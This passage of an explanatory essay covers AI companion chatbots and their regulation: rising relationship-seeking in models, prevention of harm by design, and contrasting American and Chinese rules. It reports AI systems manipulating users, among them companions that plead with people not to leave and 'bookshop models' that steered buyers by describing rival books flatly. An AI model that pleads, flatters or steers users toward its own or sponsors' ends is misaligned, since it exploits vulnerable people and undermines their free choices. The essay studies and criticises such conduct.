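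AI models became more relationship-seeking through 2025, with scores rising by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale among 100 models released since 2023. Laboratories have made some changes that work against this trend. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and the best models in the *EUDAIMONIA* tests now break its rules on social behavior much less often than the best models of April 2026 did. Deliberately making a model less warm is a bigger commercial sacrifice than adding a reminder.

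### Who should carry the burden?

All these measures leave the user with work to do. Chen and Hiniker describe an alternative in which platforms prevent the harm before it reaches users. The dating app Bumble, for example, automatically blurs nude images so that recipients don't have to see one before they can object. The equivalent for chatbots would be a companion that never pleads or an assistant that never steers people towards sponsored products.

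The arithmetic favors prevention. In the first section's invented example, leaving stopped 16% of the harm. A rule that removed half the harm at its source would stop 50% without anyone noticing anything, and if leaving then worked equally well on the remainder, the total would be

$$0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.16 = 0.58$$

or 58%. Prevention also helps people who are worst placed to leave, such as someone in the middle of a delusion.

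But it requires regulators to recognize manipulation. The bookshop models steered people partly by describing rival books flatly, and it's hard to imagine a workable law against that. How an app responds when a user tries to leave is much easier to police. An inspector can say goodbye to an app 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, presents the dispute as a difference between countries. On this account, American rules leave adults to decide how close to get to an AI and to bear the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extremes such as suicide. China's approach starts from users' vulnerability and protects them more broadly. Xin compared a draft of the Chinese Measures with the earlier New York and California laws. The contrast has since narrowed because newer American laws also treat dependence as a danger, though only for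 minors.

Age is a crude measure of vulnerability. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the Chinese Measures for relying on a single standard and propose also considering mental condition. That would cover many adults who struggle to leave. It could also lead companion companies to assess users' mental health from their most private conversations, and those assessments would be useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate those users.

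One objection to a ban is that it can take away something adults value and have knowingly chosen. China's experience supports this objection, even though the Measures allow companions for adults and encourage companionship for the elderly. They ban virtual partners and relatives only for minors. Alibaba and ByteDance still removed the companion features of their main assistants for everyone. The companies may have found it safer to remove a feature than to guess how a regulator with the power to suspend the service would interpret "inducing dependence".

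Vague duties can therefore cause the forced endings that hurt users most. A narrow ban on begging people to stay is less likely to do so, because a company can comply and keep the companion running. New York's law bans specific practices, but its penalties can reach much further. Levy reports that violations can lead to a chatbot being shut down and its data destroyed. A court that used this power to protect children could also end the relationships of adults who merely used the same app, and leave them with no data to copy.
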